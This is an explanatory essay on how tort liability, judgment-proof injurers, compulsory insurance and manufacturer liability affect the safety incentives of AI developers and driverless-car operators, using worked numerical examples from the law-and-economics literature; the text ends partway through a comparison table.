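# AI Developers Who Can Be Sued and Humans Who Cannot Pay: How Unequal Liability Affects Safety

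## Who pays when a person or an AI system causes harm

Tort law lets someone who has been harmed sue whoever caused the harm and collect money. It covers car crashes, surgical errors and exploding water heaters, and by default it also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence. In the United States, whose law is the main subject here, courts normally base the sum on the size of the harm. How much the victim actually collects depends on the defendant's assets and insurance, which differ greatly between ordinary people and AI companies.

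In a hypothetical crash, a driver glances at a phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist, who will need care for life. A court puts the harm at $5 million, counting medical bills, lost earnings and pain. The driver rents a flat, has almost no savings and has liability insurance with a $50,000 limit. (Real limits vary, and some drivers have no insurance.) The insurer pays the $50,000 and owes nothing more. The cyclist could pursue the driver for the other $4.95 million, but there is almost nothing to collect. The driver and insurer therefore cover about 1% of the harm, and the cyclist, the family, the taxpayer and perhaps a health insurer bear the rest.

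Now suppose the car at the same junction is driverless, meaning that no human is responsible for supervising it, as with Waymo's taxis. Its software misreads the light and the car hits the same cyclist. There is no driver to sue, so the cyclist sues the company that operates the car. If the company is liable, it pays the whole $5 million, which is a hundred times what the driver and the driver's insurer paid between them for the same injury.

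### Compensation and deterrence

Lawyers and economists usually give tort law two aims, to make good victims' losses (compensation) and to give people a reason, ahead of time, to avoid causing losses (deterrence). The cyclist hit by the human driver gets almost no compensation from the driver, but other sources, such as the cyclist's own health insurance, can provide it. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites estimates that legal and administrative expenses come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Much of the economic case for tort law therefore rests on deterrence, which the cyclist's health insurance does not provide, because paying the cyclist's bills gives the driver no reason to put the phone away.

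Deterrence works by making people bear a cost themselves, so that it counts in their decisions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) applies this idea to AI developers, who create risks for outsiders when they train and deploy powerful systems. The textbook remedy is to make the developers bear the cost of those risks.

The driver in the example bears very little of the cost of the harm, since even the $50,000 comes from an insurer. Insurance still gives people some incentive to be careful, because premiums that follow risk make them pay for their expected losses in advance and in instalments, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains. But this driver's premiums reflect only the first $50,000 of any harm.

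This may not matter much on the road. Shavell suggests that lawsuits may do little to make people drive safely, since drivers already fear injury to themselves and criminal penalties. The managers of a driverless taxi company are not in the car, so the prospect of paying damages probably does more to make them careful, though regulators and the company's reputation also matter.

### How much care is enough

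Care is whatever an injurer does to make each unit of an activity safer, such as driving slowly or testing a model before release. More care is not always better, because care costs something too. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that would do harm of 100:

| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
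| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents expected harm of 5. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 but prevents only 2 more. Moderate care therefore has the lowest total cost, even though high care leads to the fewest accidents. An injurer who must pay the full 100 after every accident bears the totals in the last column, and so will choose moderate care without being told to.

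An injurer's choice of care depends on how much they would have to pay. If they could never pay more than 20, moderate care would cost them 3 but lower their expected payments by only 1, so they would take no care. This is underdeterrence, which occurs when liability is too small to make an injurer take worthwhile precautions or limit a harmful activity. If courts instead charged 200 for a harm of 100, high care would become the cheapest option for the injurer, at 22 against 23 for moderate care, even though the extra precautions cost society more than they save. This is overdeterrence, which occurs when liability discourages an activity, or forces precautions, beyond what reduces total social cost. Economists' formal models of injurers who cannot pay give less tidy results than this arithmetic.

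### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Whether someone who causes harm has to pay for it depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, people are liable only if they took less care than the law requires. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives speeding, texting at the wheel and drunk driving as typical failures. A driver who hits someone despite taking reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they took enough care. American courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

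Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm from a defective product. For most purposes it is closer to negligence than to strict liability, though lawyers often call it strict. Weil and colleagues explain that in most states, a driverless car has a defective design only if a feasible alternative would have made it substantially safer without comparable sacrifices in price or performance. The strictest branch covers manufacturing defects, where a single unit departs from its intended design. That branch is poorly suited to software, because every copy is the same.

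When a person is driving, liability depends on how that person drove. When the car drives itself and nobody has to pay attention, liability will probably pass to the vehicle's maker or software provider, a change that Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025) calls fundamental for the structure of car insurance. Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot fall in between, because they steer and brake while a human must supervise. Weil and colleagues expect that victims of a crash with such a system switched on will sue both the driver and the manufacturer, partly because it is hard to tell who was at fault and partly because some drivers cannot pay.

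The law is less settled for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that they owe everyone a duty of reasonable care. It is uncertain whether they also face product liability, since most courts that had considered the question did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

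The driverless taxi company does not automatically owe $5 million. The cyclist has to show a defect or a lack of care, which may be harder with a company's software than with a driver who was holding a phone. In the example, the company and the driver differ in what they pay after a court has found each of them liable.

### How much of the activity there is

Total harm depends on both how carefully people act and their activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity they do, such as how many miles they drive or how many models they deploy. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is slightly prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the choice of route negligent, so a truck driver who drives carefully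 pays nothing for the added danger. Under strict liability, the same driver would pay for any harm they caused along the way, and would take the prettier route only if it was worth more to them than the risk it put on others.

Shavell shows that when a firm must pay for every injury it causes, it adds the expected cost to its prices, and customers buy less of whatever is dangerous. Under negligence, a careful firm does not have to pay for the injuries it causes, so it leaves their cost out of its prices. Its product then sells too cheaply, and people use too much of it.

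The line between care and activity level is hard to draw for AI. Weil argues that a developer cannot be found negligent when its model fails in ways nobody knows how to prevent, because there was no precaution to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model at all can count as a failure of care. A jury would be unlikely to side with a company whose defence was that it had no way to make its product safe. That prediction seems right for shocking cases, but it is less certain for ordinary ones, where the company can show that its testing matched the rest of the industry's.

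### Damages

The $5 million in the example is compensatory damages, meant to cover the victim's loss. A court can add punitive damages to punish and deter, usually only where the defendant behaved outrageously or with reckless indifference to others. Economists give a different reason for awarding more than the actual harm, which is that some injurers escape liability. Shavell notes that if victims identify and sue a polluter only half the time, doubling the award makes the polluter's expected payment equal the harm. By the same reasoning, a company whose crashes always come to light and which always pays should not pay extra. Larger awards also have no further effect on a driver who could not pay the original one.

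### Solvent for a crash, judgment-proof for a disaster

An injurer is judgment-proof if their assets and insurance cannot cover all the damages a court could award, and solvent if they can. The same party can be either, depending on how their resources compare with the harm. For example, a driver with a $50,000 insurance policy may be solvent after denting a car door but judgment-proof after seriously injuring a cyclist.

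Companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose the driverless taxi operator belongs to a group that could raise $100 billion from assets and insurance, all of it within a court's reach. The group could easily pay for a $5 million crash. But if another of its AI systems contributed to a $1 trillion disaster, such as an attack on the power grid or an engineered disease, the group could pay only 10% of the cost before it failed, which would put it in roughly the same position as the driver.

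A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause could leave victims uncompensated, and it also has less reason to prevent the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. The developer's own expected loss is the same for both, because either accident would bankrupt it and it cannot lose more than it is worth. Under strict liability, it therefore has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

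The court can't always collect from someone else either. If a terrorist group used the model to build a weapon, the group would be liable too, but Weil and colleagues note that terrorists are unlikely to have much that a court could seize. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the catastrophe would be too large for compensation to be practical. In the most extreme cases, the courts might no longer be working. His remedy relies on punitive damages after near misses, which are incidents that caused limited harm but could easily have been catastrophes.

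### Two claims about AI

People who worry about AI liability tend to make one of two complaints. One is overdeterrence, where liability holds back AI that is safer than the people it would replace. The other is underdeterrence, where liability gives developers too little reason to prevent disasters whose damages would exceed their assets.

The crash is a simple illustration of the overdeterrence claim. Suppose that over some number of miles human drivers cause ten such crashes, which do $50 million of harm, and the drivers' side pays $500,000. Over the same number of miles, driverless cars cause one such crash, and the operator pays $5 million. The driverless cars do 90% less harm, but their operator pays ten times as much. If the operator recovers the money through fares, some people will drive themselves instead of taking the taxi, which is more dangerous. The example is deliberately extreme,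 since most crashes do far less than $5 million of harm and insurance covers many of them in full.

A company can face too much liability even when it pays no more than the harm it causes. Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That holds if the developer's rivals also pay for the harm they cause. The argument is weaker when the rival is a driver who leaves the victim to bear 99 per cent of the damage, because the benefit of replacing that driver goes largely to cyclists, who don't pay the fare. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue more broadly that AI may bring large benefits to third parties, and that liability could suppress those benefits.

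Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters in practice. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, counted manufacturers' fear of liability among the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. Walker Smith concluded that existing product liability law was imperfect but probably compatible with the adoption of automated driving. Manufacturers would be liable for a larger share of crashes, but there should be fewer crashes.

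Some writers argue that liability does too little to deter companies from causing harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that tort law cannot give a company a financial incentive to avoid harms that exceed its capitalisation. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the judgment-proof problem among the main reasons frontier developers spend too little on safety.

The overdeterrence and underdeterrence claims can both be true of the same firm. Alphabet, for example, controls both Waymo and the frontier developer Google DeepMind. Even a single general-purpose model might replace a careless bookkeeper for one user and help another attack a hospital network. The firm may pay more than a person would have paid for the same kind of harm, yet own too little to cover the harm from a disaster. Raising damages across the board would make companies pay more for every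 crash but collect nothing more from a company that a disaster had already bankrupted.

The claim that liability overdeters AI developers holds only if people leave a substantial share of the serious harm they cause uncompensated, and if the resulting difference in cost is large enough to change prices or delay products. The claim would be stronger if juries also awarded more for an injury caused by a machine than for the same injury caused by a person. It would be weaker if safer products had generally reached the market on time despite lawsuits, or if driverless taxis were spreading quickly while their operators paid in full for the harm the taxis caused.

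Testing the underdeterrence claim means first comparing developers' assets and insurance with the harms their AI systems could cause. The next step is to check whether firms that could not pay for their accidents took fewer precautions than firms that could, and whether regulation or compulsory insurance made up the difference. No AI system has caused a trillion-dollar loss, so most of the evidence on firms' behaviour has to come from smaller accidents and from other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power.

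## Economic models of an injurer who cannot pay

Economic theory treats the driver with a $50,000 policy and the developer facing a trillion-dollar claim alike, because neither can lose more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this limit affects the care people take, and most later models build on it.

In the model, an accident would do harm L. The injurer has assets y and spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A court may order the injurer to pay L, but the injurer cannot pay more than y. Under strict liability, an injurer who looks only at average costs therefore chooses x to minimise

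x + p(x) · min(y, L)

where min(y, L) is the smaller of the two amounts. The cost to society is x + p(x) · L. The two expressions are the same for a solvent injurer, but an accident costs a judgment-proof injurer only y, so every precaution saves the injurer less than it saves society. An injurer who could pay a tenth of the harm will take only those precautions that prevent at least $10 of expected harm for each dollar they cost. Shavell shows that care falls as assets fall, and that injurers with few enough assets take no care at all.

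### A plant that could do $10 million of harm

Suppose a firm runs a plant where an accident would do $10 million of harm to the neighbours. Each year the firm chooses one of three levels of care:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Moderate | $50,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| High | $120,000 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $140,000 |

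High care is best for society. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of y, below $10 million, expects to pay 2% of y if it takes no care, $50,000 plus 1% of y if it takes moderate care, and $120,000 plus 0.2% of y if it takes high care. Going from no care to moderate care costs $50,000 and saves an expected 1% of y, which is worthwhile only if y is more than $5 million. Going from moderate to high care costs another $70,000 and saves an expected 0.8% of y, which is worthwhile only if y is more than $8.75 million.

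Under a negligence rule that requires high care, a firm that complies spends $120,000 and owes nothing after an accident. A firm that takes moderate care spends $50,000 and expects to pay 1% of y in damages. The two options cost the same when y is $7 million, so any firm with more than that takes high care.

Negligence does better because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. For a firm with $7 million in assets, moving from moderate to high care costs $70,000 under either rule. Under negligence, this reduces the firm's expected liability by 1% of $7 million, or $70,000. Under strict liability, it saves only $56,000, because the firm still pays for the accidents that happen 0.2% of the time.

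| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Firm's own cost | Social cost | Care under negligence | Firm's own cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | None | $80,000 | $200,000 | None | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| $6m | Moderate | $110,000 | $150,000 | Moderate | $110,000 | $150,000 |
| $8m | Moderate | $130,000 | $150,000 | High | $120,000 | $140,000 |
| $10m | High | $140,000 | $140,000 | High | $120,000 | $140,000 |

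The two rules lead to different levels of care only when the firm has between $7 million and $8.75 million. A firm that could pay for most of the harm may therefore take more care under negligence. If a firm could pay for only a small part of the harm, the choice of rule does not affect its care, unless the care that courts demand costs very little.

### Careful injurers who do too much

The table also shows a weakness of the negligence rule. With $10 million of assets, the firm takes the right care under both rules, but under negligence it bears only $120,000 of the $140,000 social cost. The neighbours bear the other $20,000, which is the expected harm from accidents that happen despite high care. If the plant earns $130,000 a year before these costs, its owner will keep it open under negligence and make $10,000, although society would be better off without it. Under strict liability the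 owner would bear the full $140,000 and close the plant.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave a general proof that strict liability gives solvent injurers who harm strangers reason to choose both the right level of care and the right level of activity. Under negligence, they take the right care but do too much of the activity. In his example of a competitive taxi trade, fares under negligence leave out the cost of injuries to pedestrians, so passengers take too many rides.

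Courts could partly correct this by requiring more care than would otherwise be ideal, which discourages some of the activity by making it more expensive. Shavell also mentions taxing the activity in addition to imposing negligence liability. The problem is smaller when the victims are the firm's own customers and know the risk, because they treat it as part of the price and buy less, whereas bystanders have no such influence on sales.

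Strict liability has a drawback when victims can also affect the risk. If drivers pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian, they will drive the right number of miles, but pedestrians will walk too much beside busy roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both activity levels right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

American courts also generally apply strict liability to a dangerous activity only if it is uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers this a mistake.

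A lack of assets makes excessive activity worse under both rules. The plant owner with $4 million bears only $80,000 of a social cost of $200,000, and so would run the plant for a return of just $90,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could never lose more than $100 million. An AI developer could reason the same way when deciding whether to release a model.

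### When care costs money

In Shavell's 1986 model, care is effort, such as driving attentively, and leaves the injurer's assets untouched. Firms mostly pay for safety with money, which leaves less for victims to collect. Beard first noticed in 1990 that this lowers the cost of care to a firm that an accident would bankrupt, and Miceli and Segerson explain why in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (2002). If such an accident has a 30% chance of happening, a dollar of care costs the firm 70 cents in expectation, because 30% of the time it would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway. The discount can lead a firm that is nearly solvent to take more care than is best for society.

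Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this discount matters less when accidents are rarer. In the plant example, where the chance of an accident is never above 2%, paying for care out of the firm's assets changes each of the three thresholds by at most $50,000. The discount therefore gives little reason to expect AI developers to take too much care against unlikely disasters.

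MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the ranking of the two rules can also reverse when injurers pay for care in money, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. The explanation depends on causation, which Shavell's model leaves out. A careless defendant does not have to pay for an accident that would have happened even with proper care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that this exemption can remove the advantage of negligence.

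In the plant example, a firm taking moderate care has a 1% chance of an accident, which high care would reduce to 0.2%. If courts excuse the firm for accidents that high care would not have prevented, it expects to pay 0.8% of y. High care then becomes worthwhile once y reaches $8.75 million, the same threshold as under strict liability. When care costs money, negligence can do worse than strict liability, because the discount on care depends on the chance of having to pay, which is lower under negligence.

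The result assumes that courts can tell which accidents were unavoidable. If a court asks only whether carelessness was the more likely cause, the firm with moderate care loses every case, because high care would have prevented four out of five of its accidents. The threshold then returns to $7 million. Negligence probably keeps much of its advantage where carelessness greatly increases the risk, and loses it where even a careful firm would have had most of the same accidents.

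### Care that makes accidents smaller

In the plant example, care makes an accident less likely but does not change the damage it would do. Other precautions, such as lifeboats and seat belts, limit the damage from an accident. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) shows that the effect of limited assets depends on the kind of precaution available.

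At a different plant, the chance of an accident is 1% whatever the firm does. An accident would do $10 million of harm, or $4 million if the firm spends $30,000 on containment. Containment therefore reduces expected harm by $60,000, twice what it costs. But suppose the firm is under strict liability and has assets of $5 million. With containment, it expects to pay $30,000 plus 1% of $4 million, or $70,000. Without containment, an accident would bankrupt it, so it expects to lose 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. The firm therefore goes without, even though with containment it could have paid the victims in full. Containment would lower the firm's expected costs only if it had more than $7 million in assets.

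A firm in this position spends nothing on limiting the damage, since it will lose everything in an accident either way. A negligence rule helps a good deal, because if courts require containment, any firm with more than $3 million will buy it, regardless of the causation rule.

Some firms can take precautions both to prevent accidents and to limit the damage from them. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find that such a firm may drop its damage-limiting measures entirely and spend too much on prevention. Judging by these models, liability gives an AI developer the least incentive to pay for measures that would contain a disaster already under way.

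Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that, in Shavell's basic model, a firm that can pay for only half the harm it causes takes the same care as a solvent firm that escapes liability half the time. However, larger damage awards would make only the solvent firm take more care. Miceli and Segerson show that a firm takes no care if its assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, because nobody gains by suing it.

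### Firms that put their assets out of reach

A firm can choose how much of its wealth a court could reach, for example by borrowing against its assets. In bankruptcy, lenders with loans secured by particular assets generally collect from those assets before accident victims do. If the owner of the $10 million plant borrows $6 million against it and takes the cash out of the firm, victims can reach only the remaining $4 million, and the firm switches from taking high care to taking none.

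In *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008), Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier model a business owner who might harm bystanders and who borrows too much because secured debt shields assets from the victims. Paying victims before lenders stops the excessive borrowing, but it also weakens the owner's reasons for care, since lenders who stand to lose money in an accident charge more for their loans and leave the owner with less to lose. Che and Spier favour a compromise in which lenders come first only up to a fixed limit, and victims come before any further debt.

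A firm can also pass dangerous work to someone who cannot pay. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that how a regulator divides a penalty between a company and its contractor affects safety when the contractor may be unable to pay and the company has no duty to leave it with enough money. Part of any fine on the contractor then goes unpaid, so the larger the contractor's share, the less the two expect to lose in an accident and the less care the contractor takes. Earlier theory held that the division makes no difference because the two can shift the cost between them by contract.

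If the company that hired the contractor has most of the bargaining power, the regulator should therefore put the whole penalty on the company to make accidents as unlikely as possible. If the contractor has most of the power, the same penalty can lead to too much care, and Pommey would reduce the total penalty. The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A rich developer whose model reaches the public through a start-up with few assets would escape much of the cost of an accident if the law held only the start-up liable.

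The law can make a richer party pay for harm that someone else causes, as when parents are liable for their children or employers for their employees. Shavell expects such rules to reduce risk to the extent that the liable party has assets to lose and can influence the injurer's behavior.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A regulator can also order particular precautions. This controls care directly if the regulator knows what to order, but a firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so it has no reason to do less of the activity. Compulsory insurance can affect both care and activity.

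People who cannot pay for the harm they might do have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward damages they would never have had to pay without insurance. People who dislike risk may still buy cover if they have enough assets to protect, but in the model those with few assets buy none. People who consider only average costs never buy it when their assets are smaller than the harm.

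An insurance mandate forces such injurers to pay a premium, but its effect on their care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Suppose the law requires the owner of the first plant, who has $6 million and would take moderate care without insurance, to insure for the full $10 million. If the insurer can observe care, it charges $200,000 for a plant with no care, $100,000 for moderate care and $20,000 for high care. High care is then the owner's cheapest option, at $140,000 including the cost of the care itself, and it is also best for society.

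If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same whatever the owner does, and the owner pays nothing more after an accident. The owner therefore takes no care, which doubles the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. The insurer expects this and charges $200,000. The mandate has made the plant more dangerous, but it still has the benefit of making the owner pay the full expected harm, so the owner will close the plant if it isn't worth that much.

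Insurers can observe some precautions more easily than others. Shavell suggests that an insurer could cheaply check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but might struggle to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer of AI developers could probably confirm that a developer had commissioned outside tests of a model more easily than it could judge how seriously the developer took the results.

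Insurance can make injurers less careful even when it covers far less than the harm. Someone with $200,000 who causes $1 million of damage loses everything, with or without a $500,000 policy. But if the premium is $30,000, buying the policy leaves them only $170,000 to lose, and Shavell shows that they will take slightly less care as a result.

The alternative is a minimum asset requirement, which bars anyone with less than a set amount from the activity. It keeps out the people who would have taken the least care and doesn't change the care taken by those it lets in, whereas insurance can weaken their incentives. But it also excludes people whose activity is worth more than the harm it would probably do. For example, the operator of a chemical plant might easily afford its $100,000 of expected harm but not the millions that an actual accident would cost. For this reason, Shavell finds that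 the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

When insurers can observe how much care injurers take, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Required insurance makes people with few assets behave as though they had more, and it lets anyone who can afford the premium take part in the activity. If insurers cannot observe care, either requirement can be better, and Shavell gives an example of each.

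In the first example, an accident would do harm of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening whatever anyone does, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while the rest gain 15 and should take part. An asset requirement deters the first group only if it is as high as 50, because a 10% chance of losing 50 then offsets their gain of 5. But that also shuts out people in the second group who have less than 50. Compulsory insurance does better because it costs everyone 10, so those who gain 5 stay out and those who gain 15 take part if they have at least 10 to spend.

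In the second example, care costs 2.49 and reduces the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes care because it saves them 2.5 on average, slightly more than it costs. Someone with assets of 20 doesn't, because it would save them only 1. An asset requirement of 50 admits only the careful group. An insurance requirement high enough to deter the careless group would also make the careful group buy insurance. After paying the premium, they would have about 46 left to lose, so care would save them only 2.3 and they would stop taking it.

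In the second example, a small premium changes behaviour only because care was barely worthwhile to begin with. The example proves that asset requirements can be better, but not that they often are. Firms can also pay premiums more easily than individuals can, because they can borrow against expected profits. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance for the full harm is desirable for firms that endanger strangers, as long as insurers can observe care.

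## Economic models of a safer machine competing with people who underpay

Drivers who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause travel more cheaply than they should. A company that sells rides in driverless cars has to compete with that low price, even if its cars are safer.

Suppose a human-driven car costs 60 cents a mile to run and does an average of 10 cents of harm to other people. The driver pays 4 cents of that, mostly through insurance premiums, and the victims bear the other 6. A driverless car costs 63 cents a mile to run and does 2 cents of harm. The company pays all of it and adds it to the fare. (These figures are invented, including the machine's safety advantage.)

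| Cents per mile | Human driver | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 60 | 63 |
| Harm to others | 10 | 2 |
| Harm paid for | 4 | 2 |
| Cost to the user | 64 | 65 |
| Cost to society | 70 | 65 |

Someone who looks only at the price will choose the human-driven car, which saves them a cent a mile but leaves society 5 cents a mile worse off.

The machine prevents 8 cents of harm, so society is better off with it as long as it costs less than 8 cents more to run than the human-driven car. But users will pay only 2 cents more to run it, because switching lowers their bill for harm from 4 cents to 2. They therefore keep the human-driven car when the machine costs between 2 and 8 cents more to run, even though the machine would be better for society. This 6-cent range equals the harm that the driver leaves unpaid. If the machine's extra running cost fell below 2 cents, people would switch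 to it even though drivers still underpaid.

### Four ways to change the price

| Change | User's cost, human driver | User's cost, machine | Users choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 65 | Human driver |
| Drivers pay in full | 70 | 65 | Machine |
| The law waives the machine's liability | 64 | 63 | Machine |
| The machine stays liable but earns a 6-cent credit | 64 | 59 | Machine |
| Juries triple the machine's bill | 64 | 69 | Human driver |

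If drivers pay in full, users see the true cost of both options and choose the machine. The company is as solvent as before, so its ability to pay did not cause the original problem. Drivers would only need to pay more than 5 of the 10 cents for users to choose the machine.

Waiving liability for the machine also gets people to switch, but it removes the company's financial reason to keep the machine safe. Suppose the company could save 1 cent a mile by leaving out a backup sensor, and that this would raise the harm from 2 cents a mile to 9. A liable company would keep the sensor, because removing it would raise its total cost from 65 cents to 71. With a waiver, removing the sensor lowers the company's cost from 63 cents to 62. The machine would then cost society 71 cents a mile, more than the human driver it replaced. Regulators or worried customers might still prevent this. The company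 would also have no financial reason to pay half a cent for an improvement that prevented one cent of harm to bystanders.

The credit avoids this problem. It equals the 6 cents that the driver leaves unpaid, so the machine is now 5 cents cheaper for the user, which matches its advantage to society. The company still pays for every crash, so it gains by preventing them. But the credit costs taxpayers money, and it makes travel too cheap. A trip worth 60 cents a mile to the passenger would go ahead at a fare of 59, although it costs society 65. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the credit doesn't replace any dangerous driving.

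Tripled awards make the machine 5 cents a mile more expensive than the human driver. To compete, it would have to be 2 cents cheaper to run than the driver. Overpayment can also distort the choice even if human drivers pay in full for the harm they do. A machine that cost 65 cents to run and did 2 cents of harm would cost society 67 cents a mile, against 70 for the human driver. With tripled awards, its users would pay 71 cents, so they would choose the human driver. Whether juries actually overcharge companies is an empirical question.

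In this example, liability discourages the safer machine because drivers pay too little for the harm they cause or the company pays too much. If drivers and a solvent company each paid exactly for the harm they caused, liability would not put the company at a disadvantage.

### Making the manufacturer pay what the user cannot

The law could make human driving bear more of its cost instead of subsidising the machine. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) study a rule they call residual-manufacturer liability, under which the user of a product pays first for any harm to others and the manufacturer pays whatever the user cannot. Their main example is guns, but the model covers any product that can injure bystanders.

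In the model, manufacturers compete until the price just covers their costs. They can make the product safer, and buyers can see how safe it is before they buy. Users can then make an accident less likely by taking care. The manufacturer can always pay its share.

Hay and Spier show that when users can pay for the harm they cause, the law should hold only them liable. As in Shavell's model of strict liability, these users then take the right amount of care and buy the right quantity, and they also pay extra for worthwhile safety features. Users who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care, want cheap products without safety features, and buy too many.

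Residual-manufacturer liability, which makes the manufacturer pay whatever damages the user cannot, corrects the last two problems. The manufacturer adds the expected shortfall to the price, so people buy less. It also designs a safer product, because it and the user together bear the whole harm. Users still take too little care, but making them pay first gives them as much reason to take care as their assets allow. Hay and Spier make users pay first because the manufacturer cannot see or control what users do after the sale, whereas buyers can see the manufacturer's safety work before they buy.

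In the example, the rule would make the manufacturer of the human-driven car pay the missing 6 cents a mile. Driving would then cost 70 cents a mile, and users would choose the machine. Manufacturers of ordinary cars would also gain by fitting better automatic brakes. Over 150,000 miles, 6 cents a mile comes to $9,000. If the manufacturer added that to the purchase price, buyers would compare the two kinds of car correctly, but after the purchase each mile would still cost the owner only 64 cents.

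### When residual-manufacturer liability fails

The rule can do harm when some buyers are much more dangerous than others and the manufacturer cannot tell them apart. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 possible buyers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99. The last does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them could pay any damages. Each buyer values the product at more than its production cost plus the harm they do, though the dangerous buyer does so by only a penny.

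If only users are liable, the price is $10 and all 100 people buy, for a total gain of $296.02. Under residual-manufacturer liability, the manufacturer expects to pay an average of $3 per product sold, so it charges $13. That is a penny more than the safe buyers will pay, so they drop out. Only the dangerous buyer is left, and the manufacturer must charge $310. The total gain falls to one cent.

The example is extreme, but the rule overcharges when the dangerous buyers are least put off by a higher price. If they are the most sensitive to price, the rule always does better than holding only users liable. Overcharging may be less of a problem for cars than for guns, because a car can record how far and how roughly someone drives, and the manufacturer could charge accordingly.

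Differences in wealth cause another problem. Suppose a product with the best level of safety costs $100 to make, and the manufacturer adds $20 to cover harm done by buyers who cannot pay damages. A solvent buyer would pay that $20 and then pay again after an accident. A competitor can attract solvent buyers with a product that has $20 of extra safety features instead of the liability charge. Buyers who cannot pay damages do not value those features, but if the competitor made the product cheaper, they would buy it too, and the competitor would be liable for their accidents. Solvent buyers therefore end up with extra safety features that are worth less than they cost. Hay and Spier conclude that the rule is still an improvement if enough buyers are insolvent, but not if most can pay.

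They also consider taxing the product or requiring its users to buy insurance. Either could reduce purchases but would not by itself give manufacturers enough reason to design safer products. An insurer that cannot tell dangerous buyers from safe ones would also charge everyone an average premium, which causes the same problem as in the $10 example.

It can also be hard to decide which manufacturer should pay. Hay and Spier give the example of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber combined fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck and killed 168 people. They leave open whether the suppliers of all three should be liable. A similar question would arise if someone caused harm with an AI model that one company had trained and another had built into an app.

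### Drivers who owe nothing because they were careful

Even drivers who can afford full damages can leave harm uncompensated, because under a negligence rule a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) assumes drivers can pay any amount of damages, yet finds that the wrong combination of liability rules discourages people from switching to driverless cars.

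In their model, a single manufacturer of driverless cars decides whether to invest in better technology and what price to charge. Ordinary cars are sold in a competitive market. Some drivers find it harder than others to drive carefully. Anyone who buys a driverless car saves the effort of driving carefully and passes any liability to the manufacturer.

In a simplified version with invented figures, a driver's care costs 5 cents a mile in effort and leaves 4 cents of harm to others. The manufacturer's care costs 4 cents a mile and leaves 2 cents of harm. Replacing the driver therefore saves society 3 cents a mile.

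| Rule for drivers | Rule for manufacturer | Most a driver would pay to switch | Manufacturer's cost | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Negligence | Negligence | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | 5 | 6 | −1 |
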